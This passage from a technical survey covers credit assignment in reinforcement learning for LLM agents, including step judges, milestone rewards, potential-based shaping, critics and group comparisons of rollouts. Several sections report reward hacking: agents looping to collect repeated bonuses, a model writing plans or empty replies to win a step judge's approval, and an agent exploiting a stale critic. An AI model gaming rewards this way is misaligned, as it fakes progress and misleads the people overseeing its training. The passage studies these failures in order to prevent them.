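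VisCritic mainly checks an action after the agent has taken it. A low score can trigger a retry or a step back, but this can't undo a confirmed exchange. VisCritic raised a Qwen2.5-VL agent's success rate on WebArena from 22.8 to 29.4 percent, compared with 24.9 percent for GUI-PRA. On 34 AndroidWorld tasks, the rates were 24.6 percent without a judge, 27.0 with GUI-PRA and 29.8 with VisCritic, but that test was too small to establish which judge was better.

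These gains are for fairly weak agents. Qian notes that Minitap, a 2026 system, completed every AndroidWorld task by dividing the work among several agents and using programs to check the effects of their actions. There is little reason to use a model to judge a step that a program can check. None of the run-time results establishes that a judge's scores are safe to train on, a question Kim and colleagues left to future work.

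### Rewarding steps during training

Chen and colleagues used their judge to train UI-TARS-1.5-7B with PPO. Each action's reward was the judge's verdict plus a term for correct format, with no term for completing the task. The agent completed 40.5 percent of the AndroidWorld tasks (47 tasks), compared with 37.0 percent (43 tasks) for PPO with only a final score. This difference is smaller than the sampling error of a single score on this benchmark, which is about 4.5 percentage points. The comparison also favors the judge, because half of its training data came from AndroidWorld.

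Not every judge helps. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL agent on AndroidWorld tasks. It reached 39.7 percent with a final score and only 36.2 percent with step scores from GPT-4o. They argue that such a judge can reward actions that are correct but achieve nothing. Their own method, ADMIRE, replaces the judge's opinion with milestones taken from rollouts that worked:

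1. When the agent first completes a task, GPT-4o summarizes the rollout as a list of milestones, such as "search button clicked".
2. A small text-matching model compares each later action's description with the next milestone on the list. If they are similar enough, the agent gets credit and moves on to the following milestone.
3. In a successful rollout, only the actions that reach a milestone earn a bonus.
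4. In a failed rollout, every action earns the share of milestones reached, and the actions that reached them earn a bonus on top.
5. When the agent finds a better route, GPT-4o revises the list.

Suppose the exchange has five milestones and the agent reaches three before choosing medium. Every action in the rollout gets a reward of 0.6, and those that reached a milestone get up to 0.5 more. These rewards are added to the total with a weight that starts at 0.3, so most actions get 0.18 and the search gets up to 0.33. An action in a failed rollout can never get more than 0.45, while every correctly formatted action in a successful rollout gets at least 1. The search now gets more than the actions around it, but the wrong click at turn 27 still gets 0.18.

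ADMIRE reached 44.0 percent on AndroidWorld. On the hard tasks it scored 19.0 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for final scoring, but that is a difference of only about two tasks (four versus two). Revising the milestones gained little over using fixed ones written by people. The 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 52.6 percent over AndroidWorld and a second phone benchmark with ADMIRE, and 52.2 percent with the fixed milestones. The matching model agreed with human annotators on 81.3 percent of examples, slightly less often than GPT-4o, but was about 70 times faster. ADMIRE therefore made training only 13 percent slower than final scoring, while step scores from GPT-4o more than doubled the time.

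The method doesn't help on tasks the agent has never completed, which is where final scoring is weakest. Without a successful rollout, there are no milestones to extract, so a group of eight failures again provides nothing to learn from. ProgRM also takes key steps from successful rollouts, but it uses them to train a model of progress that can at least be applied to new tasks.

Milestones can also miss progress by a route that isn't on the list. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, avoid fixed milestones by organizing the judgment around what the agent actually tried to do. After a rollout ends, a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, reads the agent's own text and divides the actions into groups with a common subgoal, such as "find the order". It then writes down what the instruction requires of each group. For each action, it judges from the screenshots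 whether the action worked and whether it helped, and a fixed table turns the two verdicts into a score between 0 and 1. It scores each group in the same way, then revises the group scores after seeing all the groups. An action's reward is

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{action}}\,\big(0.1 + 0.9\, r^{\text{group}}\big)$$

An efficient search that worked scores 0.8. If its group also scores 0.8, the reward is 0.66. The click that selected "medium" worked but was harmful, so it gets 0. This judge waits until the rollout ends, because later actions often reveal what an earlier one was for, so it can supply rewards in training but can't choose the agent's next action.

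Shang and colleagues calculate how many standard deviations each step's reward is above or below the average for all steps in the group of rollouts, then add half that number to GRPO's advantage for the final result. The failed exchange had an advantage of −0.58, so its search becomes more likely only if its step reward is at least about 1.2 standard deviations above average. When all eight rollouts fail, the advantage for the final result is zero, but the step rewards still rank their actions.

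The judge agreed with human labels on 81.2 percent of key actions in one benchmark. The same model reached 67.3 or 70.8 percent with standard prompts, so the grouping and two-level scoring helped a lot. The judge still approved 27 percent of the bad actions. On a second benchmark that labels every step, it found 57 percent of the errors, and only 31 percent of the steps it flagged were errors. The most common cause of its mistakes was a lack of knowledge about the application, such as which menu contains a setting.

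The researchers then trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 75 OSWorld tasks in Chrome and two office programs, and tested it on those and 65 others. Over three evaluations, the agent averaged 34.5 percent when trained with the new method, compared with 30.4 percent with final scoring and 31.4 percent with SeekJudge, another step judge. The original agent had failed all 32 attempts at each of the 65 other tasks. On these, the agent scored 6.2 percent after training with final scoring and 9.2 percent with the new method, a difference of two tasks.

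| Step reward | Agent and test | Before training (%) | Final score only (%) | With step rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Shepherd | UI-TARS-1.5-7B, AndroidWorld | 32.8 | 37.0 | 40.5 |
| GPT-4o as judge | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AndroidWorld | 32.8 | 39.7 | 36.2 |
| ADMIRE | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AndroidWorld | 32.8 | 39.7 | 44.0 |
| ADMIRE | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, AndroidWorld | 18.1 | 26.7 | 31.0 |
| Adaptive groups | UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OSWorld (three applications) | 22.6 | 30.4 | 34.5 |

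The three purpose-built methods each beat final scoring by about four percentage points. Each gap is small enough to be partly luck, but luck is less likely to explain all three.

### Collecting the bonus without doing the task

Suppose a developer gives the agent a reward of 1 for a completed exchange and 0.1 each time it opens the right order. An agent that opens the order at turn 7 and then completes the exchange collects 1.1. But it could instead keep returning to the list and reopening the order, earning another 0.1 every two turns. With a limit of 60 turns, it can open the order 27 times and collect 2.7 without exchanging anything. Each bonus is for opening the right page, so judging pages more accurately wouldn't help.

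ADMIRE blocks this loop because each milestone counts only once and in order. GUI-Shepherd's reward is more vulnerable to it. If every approved action earns a point, 15 approved actions earn more than the eight that would have finished the task. Chen and colleagues capped rollouts at 15 steps, which limits the problem. A good judge should also mark pointless repetition as an error, but that protection depends on the judge noticing the repetition every time.

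### A bonus that cancels out

There is a way to pay for progress that makes such loops worthless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that expresses how promising state $s$ is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward shrinks for every turn of delay. The bonus pays for an increase in potential and charges for a decrease. Over a rollout of $T$ turns, the discounted bonuses add up to

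$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)$$

$$= \big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots$$

$$= \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only the first and last. If the final potential is zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't influence its starting state, so the bonuses change every policy's total reward by the same amount and don't affect which policy is best.

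In the jacket exchange, if the order page has a potential of 0.1 and the list has a potential of 0, with $\gamma = 1$, then opening the order adds 0.1 to the reward. Going back subtracts 0.1 and opening the order again adds 0.1, so 27 visits earn no more than one.

The proof requires the potential to depend only on the state, not on the action that led there. For a language model, the state is the whole context, so the potential may count the milestones reached so far. The potential function must stay fixed during a rollout, or the terms don't cancel, and the bonus must use the same $\gamma$ as the training objective. The potential must also be zero wherever a rollout can end, including at the turn limit. Suppose a completed but unsubmitted form has a potential of 0.8. If the agent stops there and keeps it, it earns 0.8 for an exchange that never happened. Setting the final potential to zero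 subtracts the 0.8 on the last turn.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, any change to the reward other than rescaling it or adding potential-based bonuses can make a worse policy look best in some environment. None of the three purpose-built training methods gives bonuses in the potential-based form, so none is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. ADMIRE, for instance, rewards the level of progress at every step of a failed rollout instead of the change in progress. A checklist score like Web-Shepherd's could serve as a potential, and Ng and colleagues describe how to build potentials from subgoals.

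With $\gamma = 1$ and zero potential at the end, potential-based shaping has no effect on GRPO's advantages. The bonuses change every rollout's total by the same $-\Phi(s_0)$, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean. Shaping can help only a method that credits each turn with the rewards that come after it. The reward from turn $t$ onward then becomes the final score minus $\Phi(s_t)$, so the potential acts as a baseline that changes from turn to turn. A good potential reduces noise, but a bad one adds noise and may make training take much longer to find the best policy, even though shaping doesn't change which policy is best. The natural choice for $\Phi$ is the chance of success from the current state, which methods such as AgentPRM learn to predict.

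### Valuing a state by its worst future step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that models game step rewards because the rewards are added up. They trained language models to solve mathematics problems, with a judge trained on human labels for individual reasoning steps. When they summed the step rewards in the usual way, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model's average score on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30 percent, from 39.5 percent before training. The judge gave high scores to steps that planned the solution, so the model learned to write plans without solving the problems.

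Their method, PURE, values a state by the worst step still to come. If $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the step rewards and $w$ is the step with the lowest one, the value credited to step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t \le w\\ 0 & t > w\end{cases}$$

Suppose four steps from the failed exchange score 0.9 for the search, 0.8 for opening the order, −0.8 for choosing medium and 0.1 for confirming. The scores sum to 1.0, so the rollout looks good, and opening more useful pages would raise the sum further. PURE instead gives the first three steps the minimum score, −0.8, and gives the last step 0. Extra steps can't raise that minimum. In practice, PURE multiplies each reward by a weight that is much larger for low rewards, then adds the results as usual, so the rest of the training code stays the same.

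PURE reached the same accuracy as training on verified answers with about 30 percent as many updates, but it only delayed the gaming. When Cheng and colleagues used step rewards alone, the model eventually learned to give empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", starting at update 270 in the run they describe in detail. The judge's score for a step doesn't depend on what comes after it, so these replies scored high even though no solution followed. Providing verified answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and gave the best average accuracy, 53.3 percent, compared with 49.3 percent for step rewards alone and 48.3 percent for verified answers alone.

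PURE may suit mathematics better than the jacket exchange. It blames the search for the wrong-size error 21 turns later, which is the problem step rewards should solve. Cheng and colleagues justify blaming earlier steps by noting that they led to the bad one. One wrong step usually ruins the rest of a proof, but an agent that opens the wrong order can go back. If the judge gives that click a low score, PURE penalizes the rollout for it even when the agent recovers and completes the exchange.

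## The case for learning to predict success

*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) argues that actions in agent tasks have no clear-cut correctness, because agents can often undo a wrong click. It also points out that a step that looks backwards can be necessary, as when an agent has to leave a page and log in before it can post a comment there. On this view, a step is good if it raises the chance of completing the task.

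Every rollout ends in success or failure, so with enough rollouts a model can learn how often the agent succeeds from a given kind of state, without anyone labeling individual steps. A turn's credit is then the change in the predicted chance of success over that turn.

The prediction is always of the current agent's chance of success. With an order page open, a weak agent might have a 30 percent chance of success and a strong one 90 percent, so predictions go out of date as training improves the agent.

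### From predictions to credit

Let $V(s_t)$ be the predicted success before turn $t$, $r_t$ the reward for that turn (zero until the last one) and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The temporal-difference error is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Each turn's credit is its own reward plus the potential-based bonus of Ng and colleagues, with predicted success, $V$, as the potential. $V$ is zero after the last turn.

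Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the errors from turn $t$ onward, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ per turn:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose a jacket exchange takes only four turns. Predicted success before them is 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, and the exchange then succeeds. With $\gamma = 1$, the credit is:

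| Turn | Predicted success before it | Error ($\lambda = 0$) | Advantage, $\lambda = 0.9$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds and opens the order | 0.2 | +0.3 | +0.69 | +0.8 |
| 2. Opens a help page by mistake | 0.5 | −0.1 | +0.43 | +0.5 |
| 3. Opens the form and picks large | 0.4 | +0.5 | +0.59 | +0.6 |
| 4. Confirms | 0.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The four errors add up to 0.8, which is the final reward of 1 minus the initial prediction of 0.2. If the exchange had failed at the last turn, only the last error would change, from +0.1 to −0.9. With $\lambda = 0$, the first turn would therefore keep its +0.3 even though the rollout failed.

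A high $\lambda$ gives a turn the right credit only on average, with a lot of noise, which is why the help page gets +0.43 when $\lambda$ is 0.9. If $\lambda = 1$ and the predictions are right, 40 percent of the rollouts that pass through the help page succeed and give the turn +0.5, while 60 percent fail and give it −0.5. The average is −0.1, the same as the temporal-difference error. A low $\lambda$ removes most of the noise but relies on the predictions. If the critic wrongly put the chance of success after the help page at 0.6, then with $\lambda = 0$ the turn would get +0.1 every time instead of −0.1.

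### Counting successes

The most direct way to find the chance of success from a state is to start from it several times and count the successes, which gives a Monte Carlo estimate. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, did this for mathematics problems. From each intermediate step, they had the model write $K = 9$ new continuations $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$ and averaged their rewards:

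$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k)$$

They used the continuations only to estimate values and updated the model on the original solutions. The estimates are right on average but imprecise. When the true chance of success is 0.5, nine continuations give a standard error of 0.17, which is larger than the effect of the help page.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested PPO's trained critic, treating the average result of 256 continuations as the true value. For most of training, the critic picked the best of five sampled next steps about as often as random guessing would. Yet it looked well trained by the usual measure of fit, because its predictions explained 70 to 90 percent of the variance in results. A critic can probably score this well by telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it rank the steps within a problem.

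VinePPO outperformed PPO and GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, each VinePPO update took up to twice as long as a PPO update, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the total time.

Returning to an intermediate state is harder for an agent than for a language model solving a mathematics problem. The language model only has to reread the text so far, but returning to the middle of a jacket exchange requires restoring the browser and the shop's database. Even if the shop allowed this, assigning credit in a single rollout by running nine continuations from each of 30 states would take more than 4,000 page loads.

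### Training a critic on final results

Training a critic on the results of ordinary rollouts takes fewer resources. *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) was an early success with this approach in phone control. Its 1.3-billion-parameter model operated Android emulators connected to live websites, which had pop-up advertisements and pages that changed during the project. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether each rollout had succeeded, with an average error of 2.8 percent against human judgments.

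DigiRL has two value functions. One predicts success from the instruction alone, and training favors rollouts that do better than predicted, mostly successes on hard tasks. The other predicts at each step whether the rollout will succeed. An action's advantage combines the change in this second prediction with the final result, which gets more weight at later steps. The agent learns to imitate actions whose advantage is above a threshold.

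DigiRL raised success on web shopping tasks from 17.7 to 67.2 percent, and on general tasks from 14.6 to 71.9 percent. Agents based on GPT-4V reached at most 17.7 percent on either set at the time. Most of DigiRL's gain came from practice and filtering, since imitating successful rollouts without the value functions reached 57.8 percent on web shopping and 61.5 percent on general tasks. The value functions added about ten points on each set of 96 test instructions.

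Two different methods from 2025 share the name AgentPRM. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trains a critic on Monte Carlo labels and then uses it to train the agent. Xi and colleagues train theirs with temporal-difference errors and use it mostly to choose actions at run time.

Choudhury's method avoids resetting the environment. The agent attempts each task several times, and each action is labeled with the average result of all the rollouts in which the agent took that action in the same state. Since the state includes the whole history, rollouts mostly share states near the start, and many later labels probably come from a single rollout. After training the critic, Choudhury trains the agent to prefer actions with high predicted success while staying close to its previous version. The agent then collects 10,000 new rollouts and the cycle repeats.

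In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, three cycles raised a 3-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 64.9 percent to 73.9, then 85.8, then 88.1 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 76.1 percent without training on the game.

The agent could still game the critic. When Choudhury kept training against one critic, the success rate peaked at 82 percent and then fell to 70 percent, while predicted success kept rising. The critic had learned only from the real results of earlier rollouts, and its predictions became unreliable as the agent's behavior changed. Choudhury also trained several critics on different parts of the data to try to detect this, but all their scores kept rising. Retraining the critic on new rollouts reduced the gaming.

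### Learning from later predictions

Temporal-difference learning trains a critic on its own later predictions, a method called bootstrapping, so the critic can learn before the final result is known. If the critic has already learned that half the rollouts that reach the order page succeed, a search that leads there should get a prediction near 0.5, even if this particular rollout later fails.

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, combine a critic that works on whole turns with a policy that learns token by token. The critic has two parts. $V(s)$ predicts the final reward before the agent chooses an action, and $Q(s,a)$ predicts it once the agent has chosen action $a$. Training moves each towards a target:

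$$Q(s_t,a_t) \rightarrow r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}), \qquad V(s_t) \rightarrow \text{average of } Q(s_t,a) \text{ over the policy's actions}$$

The targets come from slowly updated copies of the critic, which keeps them fairly stable. A turn's advantage is $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$, and the policy gradient applies it to every token the agent wrote in that turn. Because the critic assigns credit between turns, the policy can learn with methods designed for single replies.

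Predicting once per turn also shortens the chain of predictions through which errors can accumulate. Zhou and colleagues prove that the worst-case bound on the error in the advantages is $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times larger for a critic that predicts at every token, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a turn. For turns of up to 64 tokens, the bound is nearly eight times larger.

In the game Twenty Questions, PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach a score that ArCHer reached with fewer than 1,000. ArCHer keeps learning from old rollouts, which PPO discards, so better credit assignment doesn't explain the whole difference. The main experiments also used GPT-2, a very small model by current standards.

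Xi and colleagues combine bootstrapping with GAE to produce labels for their version of AgentPRM. The model learns "promise", the chance of success after an action, and "progress", the change in that chance since the previous action. If $Q_t$ is the model's prediction and $\hat Q_t$ its label, the loss for a turn is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(Q_t-\hat Q_t)^2 + \beta\big[(Q_t-Q_{t-1})-(\hat Q_t-\hat Q_{t-1})\big]^2$$

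with $\beta = 1$ in their experiments. They tested it on WebShop with a search that kept eight partial rollouts at a time and tried eight actions from each. A 3-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 76.0 percent of the tasks with AgentPRM and 54.5 percent with a model that learned only promise. Such a search needs an environment that can be copied, which rules out most live websites. In a smaller test on two text games, PPO training with AgentPRM was steadier and reached higher scores than with the other reward models.

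Xi and colleagues also report that bootstrapping beat Monte Carlo labels, which used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and led to a 70.5 percent success rate. But their Monte Carlo labels were crude and marked an action as good if any of 16 continuations succeeded. An action whose continuations each had a 10 percent chance of success would be marked good 81 percent of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether bootstrapping beats the averages that VinePPO uses.

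### Dividing up the return

Return decomposition replaces the final reward with smaller rewards along the way, based on a prediction of the final reward. In *RUDDER* (2018), the best-known example, a recurrent neural network takes the whole rollout as input and predicts its total reward, or return. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes RUDDER as then splitting the prediction into contributions from each state and action. If each contribution is the change in the prediction, the four turns of the short exchange would earn 0.3, −0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. Because these rewards arrive immediately, the agent no longer has to connect an early action with a distant result.

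In one of RUDDER's experiments, increasing the delay before the reward from 10 to 35 steps made learning 4.6 times slower with Monte Carlo estimates and 5.8 times slower with Q-learning, a bootstrapping method. With RUDDER, learning took only 9 percent longer. Hanlin Wang and colleagues applied the idea to language model agents in 2025 with SPA-RL. According to Zhang, SPA-RL trains a small model to estimate progress and credits each turn with the change in the estimate.

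### A critic that sees hidden facts

Partial observability makes credit noisy even when every prediction is right. Suppose the large jacket is in stock two times out of three, and the agent completes the exchange 75 percent of the time when it is and never when it isn't. Before the agent opens the size menu, the right prediction is 0.5. Opening the menu changes it to 0.75 or 0, so the same click gets a credit of +0.25 or −0.5 depending on the stock. A critic with access to the shop's database would predict 0.75 or 0 from the start and give the click zero credit either way. The critic runs only during training, so the agent itself doesn't need access to the database.

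Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SWEET-RL*, tested this idea on programming tasks. The agent gets a vague description of a function and can question a simulated user for up to ten rounds. The critic also sees the reference code, but the agent doesn't. Instead of predicting success, the critic learns advantages directly from pairs of rollouts on the same task, so that the turns of the better rollout add up to a higher total. The advantage of an output $a$ with $L$ tokens is

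$$A = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l \mid o, a^{<l}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l \mid o, a^{<l}, c)}$$

Here $o$ is the conversation so far, $a^{<l}$ is the output's earlier tokens, and $c$ is the reference code. The formula measures how much more likely the output is under the trained critic than under the untrained copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each turn, the agent then generates 16 outputs and learns to prefer those that the critic ranks in the top half.

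An 8-billion-parameter agent solved 40.4 percent of the test tasks after this training, compared with 34.4 percent after learning from pairs of whole rollouts without a critic. It solved only 31.2 percent when the critic couldn't see the reference code, so a critic with only the agent's view was worse than none. With a critic that had a conventional numerical output, the agent solved 36.2 percent. The method also needed more data than training without a critic, and did worse with only 3,000 rollouts. It used stored conversations, so it wasn't compared with PPO or GRPO.

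### Is the critic worth its cost?

Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate that the critic for a 7-billion-parameter model needs 112 gigabytes of memory, including its optimizer's data. The critic's poor rankings in their tests came from mathematics problems, where the model sees the whole state. An agent's critic has to handle longer histories and facts it can't observe. ByteDance had to pretrain its critics for UI-TARS-2 on final results because the early ones were so inaccurate.

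Zhang raises a more basic problem by constructing two worlds that produce identical records of histories, actions and rewards. The same action raises the expected reward by 0.5 in one world and lowers it by 0.5 in the other, so no critic could learn from those records whether the action helps. In his example, however, the action depends on a fact missing from the recorded history. An agent's record contains the context it uses to choose its actions, so the problem is more serious for recordings of people, who may have known things that the recording omits.

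*Turn-PPO* attributes part of the critic's inaccuracy to predicting at every token. Within a reply, each state adds one token to the last, but between turns a whole web page arrives. A critic handling both kinds of change tends to predict an average value. Turn-PPO makes one prediction per turn, after the agent has read the page, and gives each token in the reply the same advantage. It also clips the update for the reply as a whole.

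Treating each turn, rather than each token, as one step also makes discounting practical. The best settings were about $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward falls to 74 percent of its value over 30 turns but to almost nothing over 3,000 tokens, so the token-level version had to keep both settings at 1.

The paper compares average rewards for GRPO and both versions of PPO on WebShop and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes:

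| Task and model | GRPO | PPO, critic per token | PPO, critic per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Where GRPO remained stable, PPO with a critic per token did no better than GRPO, and PPO with a critic per turn scored only 0.02 or 0.03 higher. Even that gain may come from more varied tasks rather than better credit assignment, because on WebShop PPO spread the 256 rollouts in each batch over 256 tasks, while GRPO made 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks. The stronger evidence for critics is that PPO finished training in the three settings where GRPO crashed. On Sokoban, both methods made 16 attempts per task, so task variety doesn't explain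 the difference there.

These results come from small models in two text environments. ByteDance's preliminary comparison, which used a far larger model and real web pages, also favored PPO. *Turn-PPO* cites two other 2025 projects, GEM and ST-PPO, that usually got better results from turn-level PPO. But PPO needs careful tuning. In *Turn-PPO*, the critic's learning rate had to be five to ten times the policy's, or training could stall or diverge.

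Some newer methods predict success or progress without training a critic. TRACE does this by working backwards from the known answer. *T2SPO* (2026) stores successful rollouts and gives them as examples to TabPFN, an existing prediction model whose parameters stay fixed. TabPFN then estimates how far the agent is from success, and T2SPO uses these estimates to give each step credit in addition to the final score. T2SPO's success rates on ALFWorld and WebShop were higher than those reported for GRPO at both model sizes tested.

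## The case for comparing attempts at the same task

Supporters of comparing attempts argue that training needs neither a judge to rate each step nor a critic to estimate the value of each page, because the group of rollouts that GRPO already collects contains evidence of which steps help. If eight attempts at the jacket exchange all reach the order list, and those that search it succeed more often than those that page through it by hand, then searching should get the credit. Nobody has to define progress in advance, and the only scores are the verifier's verdicts on finished tasks.

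Comparing attempts also controls for some hidden facts that make a critic's credit noisy. When all eight attempts start from a copy of the same database, the large jacket is in stock for all of them or for none, so stock can't be the reason one attempt beat another.

GRPO compares only whole rollouts. Finer methods compare single turns, but turns that are fair to compare are hard to find. Some look for pages that several rollouts happened to visit, while others return to a chosen turn and try it again.

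### Grouping turns by page

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, introduced the best-known method of the first kind, GiGPO. It works as follows:

1. Collect a group of rollouts from the same starting state and compute each rollout's advantage, as in GRPO.
2. Find every state that occurs more than once, whether in different rollouts or in the same one, and group the turns that the agent took there.
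3. Give each turn its discounted return, which is the final reward discounted with $\gamma = 0.95$.
4. Compare each turn's return with the others in its group, and add the result to the rollout's advantage.

If $R_t$ is the turn's discounted return and $S$ is the set of returns in its group, the total advantage is

$$A_t = A^{\text{rollout}} + \omega\,\frac{R_t - \mathrm{mean}(S)}{\mathrm{std}(S)}$$

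with $\omega = 1$ in the experiments. A second version leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

Suppose three rollouts pass through the order list. Rollout A searches for "jacket" and completes the exchange 10 turns later. Rollout B opens the wrong order, goes back to the list, searches, and also succeeds. Rollout C clicks through to the next page of orders and eventually fails. Rollout B visited the list twice, so the group has four turns:

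| Turn at the order list | Turns until the reward | Discounted return | Page comparison | Rollout advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A searches | 10 | 0.60 | +0.81 | +0.71 | +1.51 |
| B opens the wrong order | 14 | 0.49 | +0.34 | +0.71 | +1.05 |
| B searches | 12 | 0.54 | +0.56 | +0.71 | +1.27 |
| C clicks "next page" | – | 0 | −1.71 | −1.41 | −3.12 |

The ranking is sensible, but the wrong order still gets a positive score because rollout B recovered. Its score differs from those of the searches only because of the discount, so with $\gamma = 1$, all three turns from successful rollouts would score the same.

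Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, with up to 50 turns per task, and on WebShop, with up to 15. The success rates are averages over three seeds, and the GiGPO row gives the better of the two versions:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B (%) | ALFWorld, 7B (%) | WebShop, 1.5B (%) | WebShop, 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
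| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 75.2 |

The comparison adds only about half a second to a six-minute update. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reran two of the methods on ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and found a smaller but still large gap, 85.5 percent for GiGPO and 75.8 percent for GRPO.

In ALFWorld, more than 65 percent of states recurred. Early in training, this was partly because the agent kept looping, and some states came up more than 50 times. Late in training, most groups contained six to eight turns, which suggests that all eight rollouts were following much the same route. By then the agent probably takes the same action each time it reaches a given state, leaving few different actions to compare. When all eight rollouts fail, every return is zero and the agent learns no more from GiGPO than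 from GRPO.

### Pooling results across rollouts

GiGPO still scores the good search below average in the exchange that failed at turn 27, even against other actions taken from the same page. It values each turn by what happened in one rollout, and that rollout's return is zero.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, instead join all the rollouts of a task into one graph, with pages as the nodes and actions as the links between them. In their method, G2PO, a page's value is the average return of every visit to it, and an action's credit depends on the value of the page it leads to.

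In the eight exchanges, four rollouts searched and two of those succeeded. Without discounting, the order list has a value of 0.25 and the search results page a value of 0.5. The pages that the other four rollouts reached by hand have a value of 0. Searching therefore raises the value by 0.25 in all four rollouts that searched, including the one that later picked medium. G2PO's comparison among actions at the order list gives each search +1, which more than offsets the failed rollout's −0.58 if both have equal weight. G2PO also compares each change in value with all the changes in the graph, so a decisive step counts for more than a slightly better choice on an unimportant page.

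In effect, G2PO builds a critic by counting instead of training one, but the counts are small. With four visits, an estimated value of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.25, as large as the credit computed from it. Wang and colleagues report gains over GRPO of up to 22.2 percent on ALFWorld and 14.4 percent on WebShop.

### The same page with a different past

Two agents can look at the same page after doing different things. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an ALFWorld task in which the agent stands empty-handed at the same countertop twice. By the second visit, it has already found and moved the target object. An action on the second visit is more likely to be followed by success, even if the action itself is no better, because more of the task is done.

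He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, compare each turn within several groups. Their method, HGPO, forms one group from turns on the same page, a smaller one from turns where the previous page also matches, and so on up to $K$ earlier pages. It then takes a weighted average of the comparisons, with more weight on the stricter ones. With $K = 2$, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

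Strict matches are rare. On WebShop, 90 percent of turns shared a page with another turn, but only 40 percent also shared the two previous pages, and only 9 percent shared the previous four. Training failed when He and colleagues used only the strictest matches.

With a memory of four earlier steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a success rate on WebShop of 78.1 percent with HGPO, compared with 73.2 percent with GiGPO. The 7-billion-parameter model gained only 1.5 points from HGPO. A longer memory helped the smaller model more than better grouping did. Extending the memory from two steps to four under GiGPO raised the smaller model's success rate from 66.5 to 73.2 percent, while switching to HGPO and keeping the memory at two steps raised it to 71.5 percent. Some of the problem with mismatched histories may therefore come from the agent's limited memory rather than from how training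 assigns credit.

MCGPO, a method by Zhang, Shi and their co-authors, matches turns by recorded progress as well as by page. It splits the eight rollouts into two halves and uses the results in one half to decide which of two actions in the other half was better, so a rollout's label doesn't depend on its own luck. Over three training runs per setting, MCGPO beat GraphGPO, another graph method, by 0.5 to 1.5 points with Qwen2.5 models and by 4.0 and 5.2 points on WebShop with two Qwen3 models. The smaller gains are within the variation between runs. On WebShop, the progress record also uses information from the program that scores the purchase, including matches in price and product options, so MCGPO departs in part from the original claim that verdicts on finished tasks are enough.

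### Returning to a turn and trying again

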